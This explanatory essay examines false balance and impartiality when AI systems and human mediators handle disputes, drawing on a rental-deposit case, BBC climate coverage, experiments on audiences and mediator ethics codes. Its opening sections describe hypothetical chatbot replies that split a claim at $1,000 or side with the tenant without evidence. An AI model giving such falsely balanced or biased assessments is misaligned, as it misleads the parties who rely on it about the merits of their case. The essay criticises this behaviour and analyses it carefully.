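# False balance and impartiality when AI systems mediate disputes

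## Disputes, mediators and unequal cases

In mediation, a third party helps people in a dispute reach an agreement but cannot impose one. In arbitration, the parties agree in advance to accept the third party's decision. People now also bring disputes to AI systems, and some human mediators and judges use these systems in their work. When one party has the better case, an AI system can fail by treating the two claims as equally strong, or by favouring one party more than the facts and rules justify.

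### The deposit case

A tenant in California moves out of an apartment and asks for a $2,000 deposit back. The landlord keeps all of it, listing $200 for a hole in a bedroom door, $1,100 for a new carpet and $700 for repainting. Photographs show the door whole when the tenant moved in and broken at the end, and the landlord has a carpenter's $200 invoice for the repair. The landlord has no photographs or bills for the carpet and paint, but says the tenant ruined them. The tenant says both were old and worn.

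The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2801 (Friedman)* (2024), an analysis of a bill on deposits, sets out the rules that would decide the case. A landlord may claim only what is reasonably necessary to repair damage beyond ordinary wear and tear, and must send an itemised statement, with bills for the work, within 21 days of the tenant's departure. The tenant can sue in small claims court, and the landlord then bears the burden of proof. The bill has since become law, and landlords must now also collect photographic evidence (Quinn, 2025). Under these rules, a judge would probably let the landlord keep $200 and order the return of $1,800. However, a judge might believe the landlord about the carpet, or might find bad faith and add damages of up to twice the deposit. The case assumes that the landlord is careless with paperwork but otherwise honest.

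Suppose both parties now put the dispute to a chatbot. A poor reply would say that they both have valid points and suggest meeting at $1,000. The tenant would get $800 less than the likely result in court, and the landlord would keep five times what the documents support, even though the split sounds fair. The suggestion also treats the $2,000 as a common pot on which both have equal claims. According to Cal State Long Beach's *Know Your Rights as a California Tenant*, the deposit belongs to the tenant even while the landlord holds it, so the landlord needs a ground for each deduction.

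Another poor reply sides with the tenant. It lectures the landlord about the exploitation of renters, calls the deductions theft and urges the tenant to demand the full $2,000 plus a penalty. Leaving aside the penalty, its figure is closer to the right one than the other reply's, off by $200 instead of $800. But it dismisses a claim the landlord has documented and accuses the landlord of bad faith without evidence.

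The merits of a dispute are how well the facts and applicable rules support each party's claim. They are asymmetric when one claim has better support than the other. The $1,000 reply is an example of false balance, which means presenting or treating positions as comparably supported when they are not. Critics of journalism use the same term for news coverage that gives a weakly supported position equal space. The lecture is an example of unwarranted side-taking, which means favouring a party more than the facts and rules support. A reply that let the landlord keep everything would also be unwarranted side-taking, but in the landlord's favour.

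Professional adjudicators decide deposit disputes on the evidence and the law. Property Industry Eye, a trade news site, describes an English case in which the adjudicator assessed the landlord's charges one by one. The landlord recovered the cost of removing things the tenants had left behind, because the check-out report recorded their size and number. The adjudicator refused a contractor's supervision fee, which the law forbids landlords to pass on, and rejected many other charges as fair wear and tear or as unsupported by the report. In a second case on the site, the parties had exchanged offers before the adjudication, but the adjudicator disregarded them and considered the claim on the evidence.

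### How a language model comes to sit between two parties

A language model is an AI system that developers train on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and then train further to give the kind of answers they want. ChatGPT and Claude are products built on such models. A model's answer about a dispute depends on that training and on the text and images people give it. If nobody uploads the photographs and the invoice, the model has only the two parties' accounts to work from, or a single account if only one party is using it.

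Online dispute resolution (ODR), the use of software to settle disputes, began long before language models. *The Roles AI Is (and Should Be) Playing in Dispute Resolution*, by Schwartz-Maor and Rabinovich-Einy, traces it to the e-commerce of the mid-1990s, when buyers and sellers who lived far apart had disputes over sums too small to take to court. eBay built an early system that handled such complaints in stages and automated much of the work. ODR scholars Ethan Katsh and Janet Rifkin called the technology a "fourth party", alongside the two disputants and the human third party it supports or replaces. ODR later spread to courts and tribunals, and to family and eviction cases.

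Language models are used in disputes in several ways. A party may describe a quarrel to a chatbot and show the answer to the other side, a company or court may build a model into its complaints process, or a human mediator may consult a chatbot. *AI Mediation*, from the Program on Negotiation at Harvard Law School, describes most current AI mediation as help for trained mediators, not a substitute for them. Researchers have also put models directly into the conversation. In the experiment behind *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026), a model followed a simulated quarrel between a buyer and a seller and decided whether to intervene and what to say. *From Moderation to Mediation* (2025) tests models on both judging and steering hostile arguments online.

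### Four roles

What an AI system may properly say about the $1,800 depends on the job it has.

An adviser to one party works for that party and does not decide the dispute. It may help the tenant write a firm letter, and it may do the same for the landlord. But it should not make either one's chances sound better than they are. If the landlord asks whether the carpet claim will succeed, the adviser should say that it probably won't without a photograph or a bill.

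*Understanding Mediators' Orientations, Strategies, and Techniques* (Riskin, 1996) introduced a grid for classifying how mediators work, and the usual vocabulary goes back to it. A facilitative mediator runs the conversation and gives no view on the merits. In the deposit case, it would ask the landlord what supports each item, ask the tenant about the door, and carry proposals between them. An evaluative mediator may also assess the claims or predict what a court would decide. It could tell both parties that a judge would probably order $1,800 returned, though they would remain free to settle at another figure.

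By these definitions, the $1,000 reply fails even as facilitation because it gives a view on the merits. Telling the parties that they both have valid points and then naming the midpoint implies that their claims are about equally good, when in this case they are not.

Some writers question the labels. Irvine (2013), in *Has the evaluative label outlived its usefulness?*, noticed that mediators called other people's practice "evaluative", rarely as a compliment. One colleague who had received a request for evaluative mediation wondered whether this was acceptable. Lande (2021), in *We Should Replace Mediation Models with a Unified Conceptual Framework*, calls the two models very misleading because they rest on false assumptions about what mediators do. This is a strong criticism of the labels as descriptions of human mediators, who may analyse a claim, forecast a judgment, suggest a figure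 and press someone to accept it, all as separate acts in a single session. The labels are still useful for an AI system, because whoever writes its instructions has to decide whether it may give an opinion on the merits.

An arbitrator decides the dispute, so an AI arbitrator in the deposit case would order the landlord to return $1,800, and the parties would have to comply because they had agreed to. Schwartz-Maor and Rabinovich-Einy report that researchers have built an AI model for arbitration, but that most courts still avoid decisions made by AI.

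Mediators of either kind may also hold caucuses, which are confidential talks with one party alone. The landlord might admit in a caucus that $300 would settle the matter, and the mediator may not tell the other party without permission. An AI mediator that talks to each party separately has to follow the same rule.

The roles of mediator's assistant and arbitrator can blur in practice. The Program on Negotiation at Harvard Law School recounts a lease dispute in which a landlord wanted $550,000 from a guarantor who would pay no more than $120,000. The mediator, Myer Sankary, asked ChatGPT what figure to propose, and it suggested $275,000. Without revealing the number, Sankary asked the parties whether they would accept it if they remained stuck, and they agreed. Under that agreement, ChatGPT's number would have bound them much as an arbitrator's award does. The prospect sent them back to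 bargaining, and they settled at $270,000. ChatGPT's figure was exactly half of the landlord's claim. The published account does not describe the evidence, so readers cannot tell whether the figure reflected the strength of the claim or only a tendency to halve claims.

### Four ways for parties to be unequal

The landlord and the tenant differ in more than the strength of their cases, and a mediator who does not separate these differences will misjudge the dispute.

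The two sides' cases differ in their facts, meaning what happened and what each side can show. The landlord can show a broken door, but nobody has evidence of a ruined carpet.

They also differ in legal entitlement, and a party who is right about the facts may be entitled to only part of what they claim. Suppose photographs proved that the tenant had destroyed a carpet that was new two years earlier. An English adjudicator still could not let the landlord charge for a new carpet. The Deposit Protection Service, which runs a deposit scheme in England, uses the term "betterment" for replacing an old carpet with a new one at the tenant's expense. The adjudicator has to allow for betterment, for wear and tear, and for the possibility that cleaning or repair would have been enough.

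Power is the ability to hold out, to hurt the other side or to do without a deal. The landlord already has the money, while the tenant may need it for the deposit on the next apartment. The California Senate Judiciary Committee cites figures showing that 51.8% of the state's renters were spending more than 30% of their household income on rent in 2019. The tenant's weaker position is a good reason to worry about what they will sign under pressure, but it has no bearing on who broke the door.

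Finally, parties differ in how much they care about each issue. In the buyer-seller experiment of *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, participants divided 100 points among the issues, including whether the two sides would apologise to each other, to show how much each mattered to them. When asked again afterwards, their answers matched the earlier ones only moderately (an average rank correlation of 0.58, where 1 would mean an unchanged order), so a mediator cannot assume that priorities stay the same. Differences between the parties' priorities allow trades. A landlord who minds most about an angry online review and a tenant who needs cash by Friday may both gain if the tenant withdraws the review and accepts $1,700 today. But the tenant would be accepting less money to be paid sooner, so the agreement does not show that the landlord was owed $300.

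The merits of a dispute depend only on the facts and the parties' legal entitlements. The parties' power and strength of feeling affect what deal they will reach and how a mediator should protect them during the negotiation. A mediator can take both seriously without changing its estimate of what a court would award.

### When balance is right

Two friends who shared an apartment split the cost of a $400 sofa equally. They are moving to separate places and both want it. Each remembers the other saying "you can have it when we leave", and there are no messages or witnesses. Here their ownership claims are equal, and no one can establish what was promised. A mediator should give the two accounts equal weight and may well suggest that one friend buy the other out for half the sofa's current value, or that they toss a coin. Saying that one friend's memory sounded more convincing would be taking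 sides without good reason.

But missing evidence does not always make a case even. If the deposit dispute had no photographs or invoices, including those for the door, nobody could establish what condition the apartment was in. The tenant would still have the stronger case, because the law requires the landlord to prove the damage, though a mediator might feel drawn back to $1,000. The housing charity Shelter tells tenants in England not to worry if the landlord made no inventory or check-out inspection, since a deposit scheme is likely to reject a claim without such records. No such rule favours either friend in the sofa case.

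Balance also suits many questions that depend on values or taste. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, describes how its models should behave in its *Model Spec* (2025), which includes the question of whether to adopt a dog or buy one from a breeder. The approved answer gives the advantages of each and leaves the choice to the user. Under Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), the corresponding document for the Claude models, Claude should similarly offer several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus.

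### How avoiding one error produces the other

Developers warn their models against both pushing a view on users and giving false balance. OpenAI tells its models not to steer users towards an agenda, and not to fall back on "false neutrality" where no valid opposing view exists. Anthropic wants Claude to respect people's right to reach their own conclusions, but also to be "diplomatically honest rather than dishonestly diplomatic", and it counts vague answers given to placate people as a breach of honesty.

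A system can obey either warning without looking at the evidence. The easiest way to avoid taking sides is to make the answer symmetrical, with a paragraph for each party, a concession from each and a figure in the middle. Anyone can check for that symmetry without reading the invoice. Symmetry has a purpose in politics, and Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes training the model to treat opposing political viewpoints with equal depth and quality of analysis. A model that applied the same habit to the deposit dispute would give the undocumented claim about the carpet as much weight as the documented claim about the door.

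A system told instead to be decisive and to call out weak claims can comply just by naming a winner, and it may do so even in the sofa case, where there is none. In the deposit case, it may find that the tenant is mostly right but treat the tenant as entirely right. The tenant also has less money and more to lose, and a system pressed for a quick verdict can substitute sympathy for evidence.

A developer cannot fix both errors by choosing a midpoint between them. The $1,000 reply looks even-handed but gives the landlord $800 without support. Making it blunter would help only if the documents justified the bluntness. OpenAI's rule against false neutrality does not quite apply, because the landlord has a valid point worth $200. Under a more relevant guideline in the same document, models should give positions attention in proportion to their acceptance and evidential support. According to its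 *Model Release Notes* (2026), OpenAI also clarified in August 2026 how its models should handle false or unsupported premises, which applies here because the claim that "the tenant ruined the carpet" is so far unsupported.

Equal treatment means applying the same standard to both sides, even if the results differ. OpenAI gives the example of two students, Mike and Maria, who hand in the same proof of Pythagoras's theorem and must get the same score. If Maria's proof had contained a gap, the same marking scheme would have given her a lower score. In a dispute over a rental deposit, a mediator applying this principle would check each item on the landlord's list for a photograph and a bill, and would make the same check if the tenant were claiming money.

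## False balance in journalism and what it does to audiences

Journalists have long had to report disagreements in which one side has better evidence. They usually quoted both sides and let readers judge. Psychologists have since tested what readers and viewers conclude from opposing claims presented this way.

### Why reporters adopted balance

Balance became routine in British and American newsrooms in the first half of the twentieth century. Terzian (2025), in *The epistemic dangers of journalistic balance*, connects it with the prestige of scientific objectivity and reporters' wish to count as professionals who observe without taking part. It also suited the democratic ideal that citizens should hear the arguments and make up their own minds. Entman (1989) defined balance as giving legitimate spokespersons of the conflicting sides "roughly equal attention".

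Reporters also had a practical reason to balance their sources. A reporter with no training in physics and an hour until deadline cannot tell which of two scientists is right, but can quote both accurately. In 1992, Dunwoody and Peters called balance in science news a "surrogate for validity checks". Balance also protects the reporter, who can answer a charge of bias by pointing to the two quotations.

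News organisations sometimes give false balance even when they have had time to check a claim. During the 2019 British election campaign, the Conservative Party said that it was building 40 new hospitals, which public documents contradicted. Hughes and colleagues (2023), whose study Terzian discusses, compared how different parts of the BBC handled the claim. The BBC's fact-checkers said on its website that the claim was wrong. Its main evening television bulletin reported the claim by Boris Johnson, the Conservative leader, and a rebuttal from Jeremy Corbyn, the Labour leader, without saying who was right. Because the BBC had already checked the claim, Hughes and colleagues suspect that editors feared looking biased in the more prominent programme.

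### Climate change and the BBC

Climate change is the best-known case of false balance. Scientists nearly all agreed that humans were warming the planet, but news reports kept pairing them with people who denied it. Boykoff and Boykoff (2004) called this a form of "informational bias" because giving the two positions equal treatment misinformed readers about the state of the science.

In the summer of 2018, BBC Radio Cambridgeshire invited Rupert Read, a Green Party campaigner, to debate a climate change denier on the question "Is climate change real?" Read refused and the station found a replacement. At the time, about 97% of climate scientists agreed that climate change was real. Terzian points out that the wording was itself misleading, because a yes-or-no question implies that the answer is still open. A debate between the same guests about which measures governments should take first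 would not have implied that the existence of climate change was an open question.

The BBC had known of the problem for years. Koehler (2016) recounts in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* that a 2011 review for the BBC Trust, then the BBC's governing body, suggested that some of the broadcaster's science coverage had fallen into false balance. The BBC began running workshops for reporters. In 2014 the Trust asked programme-makers to try to establish "where the weight of scientific agreement may be found" and to make it clear to audiences. Vanden Heuvel, in *The Distorting Reality of ‘False Balance’ in the Media*, praised the BBC for acting on a fault that other media organisations had but did not act on. But the Cambridgeshire debate took place four years later. A BBC editor told Poynter (2020), a journalism institute, that the BBC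 had been slow on climate change and had stopped giving deniers space only after a decision in the autumn of 2018.

British broadcasters must now observe "due impartiality". *Broadcast Code Section 5*, issued by the British communications regulator Ofcom, defines impartiality as not favouring one side over another, and "due" as adequate or appropriate to the subject and the programme. The rule does not require broadcasters to divide time equally or to air every argument. News must also meet a separate standard of due accuracy. In 2026 Ofcom proposed extending the impartiality rules to the BBC's online material. The BBC changed its own guidelines in September 2025, and Broadcast's *Corporation places much-debated topic ahead of accuracy in refreshed guidelines* reports that they now put impartiality before accuracy.

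People still disagree about what the rule demands. One critic of a BBC film about Donald Trump thought it should have commissioned an "equally aggressive" one about Kamala Harris. Prospect's *The BBC has bigger impartiality problems than its coverage of Trump* (2025) calls this a bizarre idea of equivalence and agrees with the BBC executive who rejected it. In *The BBC's Dangerous Attempt to Balance Truth With Lies*, former BBC reporter Howse (2026) argues that when one side lies and the other tries to tell the truth, the BBC's approach inevitably favours the liar. "Inevitably" is too strong for the rule as Ofcom words it, because an editor may give a false claim less time and say that it is false, but the complaint is fairer when applied to editors who read "impartial" as "equal".

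False balance also occurs outside Britain and on subjects other than climate. *Paracetamol in pregnancy*, a 2026 review, describes it in coverage of the US president's September 2025 announcement warning against the painkiller. Reports presented the president's warnings and scientists' rebuttals as two equally valid sides, much as earlier reports had done with the supposed link between the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism.

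### How readers get from a dispute to a draw

Aikin and Casey (2022) gave the first detailed account of the reasoning that such reports invite, which they call bothsiderism. It starts when someone presents a question as controversial. The audience accepts this description and takes the question to be unresolved because neither disputant has convinced the other. It then concludes that it should suspend judgement, avoid taking sides, keep every voice in the conversation, or split the difference. The audience infers how strong the evidence is from the fact that people disagree about it, without examining the evidence itself.

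Suspending judgement when experts disagree can be reasonable. Terzian imagines finding an unsigned painting among a grandmother's belongings and taking it to a university's two painting experts. One says it is by a famous artist and the other says it isn't. The owner has no reason to trust either expert more and cannot spend months studying art history, so it makes sense to suspend judgement.

Now suppose the owner reads a newspaper story about a similar painting and a similar pair of experts. The story leaves out that one expert used a method that nearly all other art historians consider unreliable. The two situations look alike to the owner, who suspends judgement again for the same reasons, but this time reaches the wrong conclusion.

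Terzian, drawing on the philosopher Neil Levy, explains the effect in terms of higher-order evidence, which is evidence about how good other evidence is. A respected broadcaster's invitation suggests that the guest is credible, and a debate between two credible guests suggests that the evidence is divided. Both signals are hard to cancel, because even if a scientist refutes a guest's argument on air, the BBC's invitation still suggests that the guest is credible.

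The ordinary rules of conversation have the same effect on listeners. People expect a speaker to tell them what is relevant and no more than they need. If a reporter quotes two claims that cannot both be true, listeners look for a reason, and a natural guess is that experts are split or that each side has some merit. The reporter may have had another purpose, such as exposing one of the speakers as a crank, but listeners who don't already know the science have no way to tell. Terzian therefore puts most of the blame on the news organisation, which could have foreseen the misunderstanding, even though the audience draws the false conclusion.

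Koehler's experiments tested whether false balance misleads readers only because they don't know exactly how the experts are divided.

### Two comments against a full count

Koehler first used film reviews. Participants in the United States estimated the overall scores, from 0 to 100, that ten films had received on a review website. The films' titles were removed. Critics had agreed that five of the films were good and had been divided over the other five, which were mediocre. A control group saw only a table giving the number of positive, mixed and negative reviews for each film. The "balance" group also read an excerpt from the most positive review and one from the most negative, each labelled as such.

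To measure how well each person told the two kinds of film apart, Koehler converted that person's ten estimates to standard scores (z), which correct for people who use the scale generously or timidly, and then calculated:

discrimination = (sum of z for the five good films − sum of z for the five mediocre films) ÷ 5

Koehler ran the experiment three times, with 195, 300 and 301 participants before exclusions. Each time, the balance group separated good films from mediocre ones less sharply than the control group. The differences were small to moderate, at 0.29, 0.35 and 0.59 standard deviations. The largest came from the version in which participants had to rate each excerpt before estimating the film's score, which kept them from skimming. In that version, estimates for good films averaged 84.0 in the balance group and 88.9 in the control group, while estimates for mediocre films hardly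 differed. The balance group's estimates were also further from the true scores, but this difference was statistically significant only in the first version.

The second study was closer to news about public policy. Each of 393 participants saw one of four economic statements and the percentages of a panel of leading economists who agreed, were uncertain or disagreed. Two statements had strong support. For example, 93% of the panel agreed that a carbon tax is a cheaper way to cut emissions than rules on car fuel economy, and 2% disagreed. The panel was split on the other two, including whether a higher minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs (38% agreed and 36% disagreed). The balance group also read one comment from an economist on each side.

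Participants rated how far the economists agreed, estimated the chance that two economists picked at random would share an opinion, and predicted how many of 20 further economists would agree with the statement. The table nearly settles the second question, since the chance is about 0.93² + 0.05² + 0.02², or 87%, for the carbon tax and about 35% for the minimum wage. Even so, the two comments narrowed the perceived gap between the strongly supported statements and the contested ones, almost entirely because participants saw less agreement on the strongly supported ones. Participants were also less inclined to think that the economists agreed enough to guide government policy. Placing the table before or after the comments made no difference to perceived agreement. Of the three measures, the prediction about 20 further economists showed no significant effect when Koehler analysed it alone.

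Koehler offers several possible explanations without deciding between them. People may be bad at discounting an example even when they know that someone chose it for being extreme. Seeing two positions may lead them to treat the question as having two possible answers and move their estimates towards 50-50. Or the disagreement may make them less certain about related matters too. In each case, readers err despite having the relevant facts, unlike in Terzian's painting story, where the mistake is reasonable.

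These participants had no stake in the answers, and the films and economic questions were unlikely to stir strong feelings. Koehler also asked mainly about the experts' opinions, so the results show that participants misjudged how much the experts agreed, but their own beliefs may not have changed.

Han, Snook and Day (2024), in *Not every story has two sides*, found the same pattern in a legal setting. Their 254 participants read about minimisation, an interrogation tactic that critics say implies leniency for suspects who confess. The researchers described expert consensus on the tactic as either high or low, and also showed half the participants two opposing arguments. The arguments lowered perceived consensus, especially among participants told it was high, and reduced support for letting experts testify about the tactic.

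### Telling audiences where the evidence lies

Journalism scholars most often propose the weight-of-evidence statement as a remedy. The reporter quotes both sides but also says how much support each has. Sharon Dunwoody, who set out the idea in 2005, wanted reporters to find out where most of the evidence and expert opinion lay and to report that. She did not expect them to determine the truth for themselves.

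Several experiments support telling audiences where most experts stand. Kohl, Kim and colleagues (2016), in *The influence of weight-of-evidence strategies on audience perceptions of (un)certainty*, found that showing readers how experts were distributed across competing claims reduced the uncertainty that lopsided disputes can create. Imundo and the psychologist David Rapp (2021) ran three experiments on climate change in which participants saw contrarian statements, either alone or paired with the consensus view. Both versions lowered participants' estimates of expert agreement, whether or not the contrarian was an expert. But participants who then read a statement of the broader consensus showed no such drop, and some of their beliefs moved closer to the science. In Northwestern University's *The Dangers of 'Balanced' Climate Change Reporting* (2021), the two researchers recommend such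 statements as a way to report a consensus accurately while still including fringe voices.

This result is compatible with Koehler's, even though Koehler's participants went astray with a precise count in front of them, because the two studies made different comparisons. Koehler compared people who saw a count and two comments with people who saw only the count, and found that the comments did harm. Imundo and Rapp found that a statement of consensus could repair the harm done by contrarian claims. A weight-of-evidence statement may therefore help a great deal without making the opposing quotations harmless. Its form may also matter. Koehler cites work on vaccines and autism in which a numerical statement protected readers' beliefs better when it appeared with a photograph of scientists who held the majority view.

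Broadcasters could also show the weight of evidence through the guest list. Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch tested this in three experiments with German university students (101, 390 and 396 participants), reported in *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism* (2020). The students read about an invented disease and a recommended vaccine, then watched a mock television discussion in which an opponent of vaccination attacked the vaccine. The panel had either three supporters and three opponents, or five supporters and one opponent. In some versions a supporter answered the attack, and in others the supporters stayed silent. The researchers measured the students' attitudes and willingness to get vaccinated before and after the discussion.

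The discussion damaged both. Having five supporters on the panel did not reliably reduce the damage, even in the third experiment, where every guest spoke. Answering the opponent's claims did reduce it. So did a short text explaining false balance, shown beforehand to some students in the second and third experiments. This warning accounted for about 2% to 4% of the otherwise unexplained variation in how far people's views changed, on the measures where it had a significant effect. Answering the opponent's claims helped more, accounting for between 6% and 15% in the same two experiments.

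Evidence is mixed on whether warning people about false balance protects them from its effects. In an experiment on climate coverage, *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation* reports that explaining false balance in advance neutralised the effect of falsely balanced articles on perceived consensus. Information about the consensus worked even better. But Han, Snook and Day (2026), in *Fore! Does forewarning inoculate people against the false balance effect?*, found that a warning had minimal effect. Their 307 participants read a media report that nearly 90% of experts consider non-verbal cues, such as gestures and expressions, unreliable signs of lying. One group saw no further comments. The others saw either three comments from each side or five from a mainstream expert and one from a contrarian, with or without a warning about "fake debates". Balanced comments still lowered perceived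 consensus and support for policies consistent with the expert consensus.

The outcome measure cannot explain the whole conflict, since the climate experiment also measured perceived consensus. Participants in the 2026 study may have already believed that body language gives liars away, which would make a warning less effective against a contrarian who agreed with them. They had also all seen the consensus figure, so the warning may have added less. Neither explanation has direct experimental support yet, and for now a statement of where the evidence lies has a better record than a general warning about false balance.

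That evidence comes mostly from audiences with little at stake. Jenkins and Gomez (2024), in *Trump Lies, Truth Dies*, studied beliefs about voter fraud in the United States shortly before and after the November 2020 presidential election. Falsely balanced reports mostly had no effect on these beliefs, although results varied by party. Before the election, an explicit correction by the journalist reduced belief in fraud equally among Democrats and Republicans. After Donald Trump lost, the correction no longer reduced belief in fraud among Republicans.

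### How far the comparison with mediation goes

The comparison with mediation is close when facts are disputed. Suppose that a chatbot summarises the deposit case by giving one paragraph to the landlord's account of the carpet and another to the tenant's, and does not mention that the landlord has no photograph or bill. If the tenant asks a relative for advice, and the relative knows the dispute only through this summary, the relative is in the same position as the newspaper reader with the painting. The relative will assume that the landlord has some evidence, because the summary gives both accounts equal space. A human mediator who relies on the summary to prepare for a session could make the same mistake.

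Unlike news readers, the tenant and landlord have first-hand knowledge of some of the facts, such as how old the carpet was. Even-handed wording is less likely to change their minds about those facts than to mislead them about matters on which they are as dependent as any news reader, such as who has to prove the damage and how a judge would treat the missing bill. They also want to win, and Jenkins and Gomez's results suggest that a plain correction may fail with the person it disappoints. None of the experiments on news audiences measured how people respond to a balanced account of their own dispute, so the size of the effects in those experiments can't be used to estimate their size in mediation.

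A mediator also cannot copy the BBC's eventual solution, which was to stop inviting one side. A settlement needs the landlord's consent, so the mediator has to hear the landlord out even on the weakest item, but can still ask what supports each claim.

Balance is still appropriate when a dispute is about values, as when two siblings disagree about whether to sell their late mother's house or keep it in the family. Terzian's argument does not apply to such cases because it concerns factual claims that cannot both be true.

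Even on questions of fact, a private dispute rarely has an expert consensus to report. The experiments could give participants a figure such as 93% because somebody had polled economists, but no such poll exists for the carpet in this apartment. To convey the weight of evidence, a mediator has to work it out from the documents and the rules. For example, the mediator could say that the landlord, who has the burden of proof, has photographs and an invoice for the door but nothing yet for the carpet. Each party can check that statement against the file, but the mediator, unlike a reporter quoting a poll, has to judge what to include.

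## What impartiality requires of a human mediator

A mediator who tells the landlord that nothing in the file yet supports the carpet claim is being accurate, but the landlord may think the mediator is taking the tenant's side. Professional codes for mediators define impartiality in some detail but don't settle whether a mediator may say this. Mediators have argued about it for decades, and since October 2025 American lawyers who mediate have also had a relevant ethics opinion.

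### The Model Standards

The main American code is the *Model Standards of Conduct for Mediators* (2005), a joint text of the American Arbitration Association, the American Bar Association (ABA) and the Association for Conflict Resolution. It has no legal force unless a court or regulator adopts it, though according to an introductory note, others might treat it as a standard of care for mediators. In the code, "shall" marks a duty, and "should" marks a practice that a mediator may depart from only for very strong reasons.

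The code requires a mediator to base the process on self-determination, which means "a voluntary, uncoerced decision in which each party makes free and informed choices". These choices cover the process as well as the outcome, so either party may leave at any stage. A mediator must not undermine them to gain a higher settlement rate, a larger fee or the approval of court staff. A mediator cannot personally ensure that choices are informed, so the code recommends only that the mediator point out, where appropriate, the importance of consulting other professionals. In the deposit case, a mediator could do this by suggesting that the tenant talk to a housing adviser, without mentioning that the landlord has the burden of proof.

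Impartiality means "freedom from favoritism, bias or prejudice". A mediator must decline a case they cannot conduct impartially, avoid conduct that appears partial, and withdraw if they can no longer be impartial. Factors such as a participant's background, values or performance at the mediation should not sway the mediator, so a mediator should treat a landlord who rambles and shouts the same as a calm one.

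A separate standard deals with conflicts of interest, such as a past business relationship with one party. The mediator must look for conflicts and disclose them, and may then continue if all the parties agree. But if someone might reasonably think a conflict undermines the integrity of the mediation, the mediator must withdraw even if the parties want them to stay.

None of these duties mentions the merits. A mediator may provide information that they are qualified by training or experience to give, if this is consistent with the other standards, and must not knowingly misrepresent a material fact. The code does not settle whether "a judge would probably reject the carpet claim" counts as such information. Arguably it does, because impartiality concerns how people are treated, and a mediator who tests every item in the same way favours nobody. But the code lists neutral evaluation among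 the other processes that a mediator may recommend, and it requires the parties' consent before a mediator takes on an additional role. The assessment might also look partial to a disappointed landlord. A mediator can avoid most of this difficulty by asking both parties beforehand whether they want an assessment.

### What recent revisions change

The ABA's ethics committee was still citing the 2005 text in October 2025, but family mediators have a newer code, the *Model Standards for Family and Divorce Mediation* (2025), which the Association of Family and Conciliation Courts drew up with the ABA's family law section. The new standards add "a commitment to assist all participants" to the definition of impartiality, forbid mediators to pressure parties into settling, and allow them to give legal information but not legal advice. The drafters expected the ABA's House of Delegates, its policy-making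 body, to consider the standards in February 2026, but they do not appear among the resolutions in the ABA's *2026 Midyear Meeting Daily Journal* (2026).

Michigan's proposed changes respond to two rulings that exposed uncertainty over what counts as a mediator's conflict of interest, according to the State Bar of Michigan's *Consideration of Alternative Dispute Resolution Section Proposals* (2026). Mediators would have to disclose close personal relationships and, in most cases, friendships, but might not need to disclose acquaintances. In a two-party mediation, a mediator would have to withdraw if a party still objected after the mediator had made disclosures and addressed any concern about impartiality. A landlord annoyed by a mediator's frank comment about the carpet could use this rule to remove the mediator, though a party to a voluntary process can leave anyway. The bar's dispute resolution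 section sent the proposal to the state's court administrators in January 2022 and got no response. In September 2026, the section asked the bar's assembly only to support a request that the authorities consider the proposal.

In Britain, the Civil Mediation Council's draft *Code of Professional Practice for Mediators* (2026) would bar mediators from having any personal interest in the outcome. It is stricter on consent than the American code, since mediators "must ensure" that the parties settle freely and with informed consent. A tenant who accepts $1,000 without knowing who has to prove the damage has hardly given informed consent, but the draft gives no guidance on whether a mediator may supply such information by assessing the claims. The consultation on the draft ran until 14 April 2026, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's note *Civil Mediation Council Consults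 On Draft Code Of Professional Practice For Mediators* (2026).

### Susskind: mediators answer for the outcome

These codes make mediators responsible mainly for the process. Susskind (1981), in *Environmental Mediation and the Accountability Problem*, argued that this was not enough for the disputes over dams, power stations and land use that mediators in the United States had begun to take on.

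The argument starts by contrasting environmental disputes with labour disputes. In a labour dispute, the law identifies the two sides, neither really wants a strike, and they will face each other again in a few years. If both are pleased with a deal and it holds, people presume that the mediator did a good job. In an environmental dispute, it is often unclear who should take part, and an agreement can harm people who had no part in the negotiations, including future generations.

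The next premise is that a signature does not show that a deal is fair, even to the person who signed it. A powerful party can hold out until weaker ones accept a small gain because they would otherwise get nothing. All sides may then sign, "but with unequal degrees of enthusiasm". Other powerful parties learn that holding out works.

Susskind illustrated these worries with three cases. In a dispute over the Foothills water project near Denver, water users had no chance to choose a representative, although the agreement might later leave them with severe shortages. In another case, a Massachusetts power station agreed to switch from oil to coal, which might worsen acid rain across the Northeast. The mediators had worked hard on the terms of all three deals, so they had already departed from neutrality in the usual sense. But none of them seemed much concerned about people outside the talks.

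He concluded that environmental mediators should accept responsibility for protecting absent interests, for making agreements as fair and stable as possible, and for the precedents those agreements set. They should also worry about whether the parties had missed a deal better for everyone. A mediator should probably withdraw if one party sought terms unjust to another participant or to someone absent. People affected by a mediator's work also needed a way to "chastise, sue, or fire" the mediator, and he thought attaching mediators to courts or government agencies would achieve this better than licensing them. He admitted that such a mediator might struggle to keep the appearance of neutrality and the parties' trust.

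### Stulberg: a committed mediator loses candour and principle

Stulberg's reply, *The Theory and Practice of Mediation*, focused on the admitted drawback. Parties negotiate because neither can get what it wants alone, and a mediator has no power to impose a result. The mediator's usefulness therefore depends on what the parties are willing to reveal. They will tell a neutral mediator their priorities, the trades they would accept and their internal quarrels, because the mediator has no preferred outcome to pursue with that knowledge.

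Suppose a negotiating team privately wants to drop a demand that only one of its factions supports. A mediator who knows this can argue against the demand in front of everyone, which gives the team a face-saving way to drop it. But if the mediator favours a particular outcome, the team has to limit what it tells the mediator, as it would with an opponent.

Stulberg also argued that a mediator committed to an outcome has no settled rules to follow. The Foothills mediator was a congressman who had publicly backed one party's position before he stepped in, and the parties knew he could hurt them in Washington. His intervention apparently worked. But wanting a good result does not settle whether such a mediator may threaten political retaliation, schedule meetings so that objectors cannot come, or pass on confidences, all of which a commitment to neutrality rules out.

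A mediator does not know who the absent people are, what they would have said or what mattered most to them, but can press the parties to think about outsiders who could block the deal. Stulberg would use a different procedure for any kind of dispute in which mediation cannot protect the public interest. Finding the best possible deal would require forecasts of jobs, taxes, population and much else, and nobody has authorised a mediator to block a deal that falls short. A defender of Susskind could reply that a mediator who announces these aims at the start has the parties' consent. Stulberg accepted that parties may want such a service, but thought it closer to hiring an expert than to mediation.

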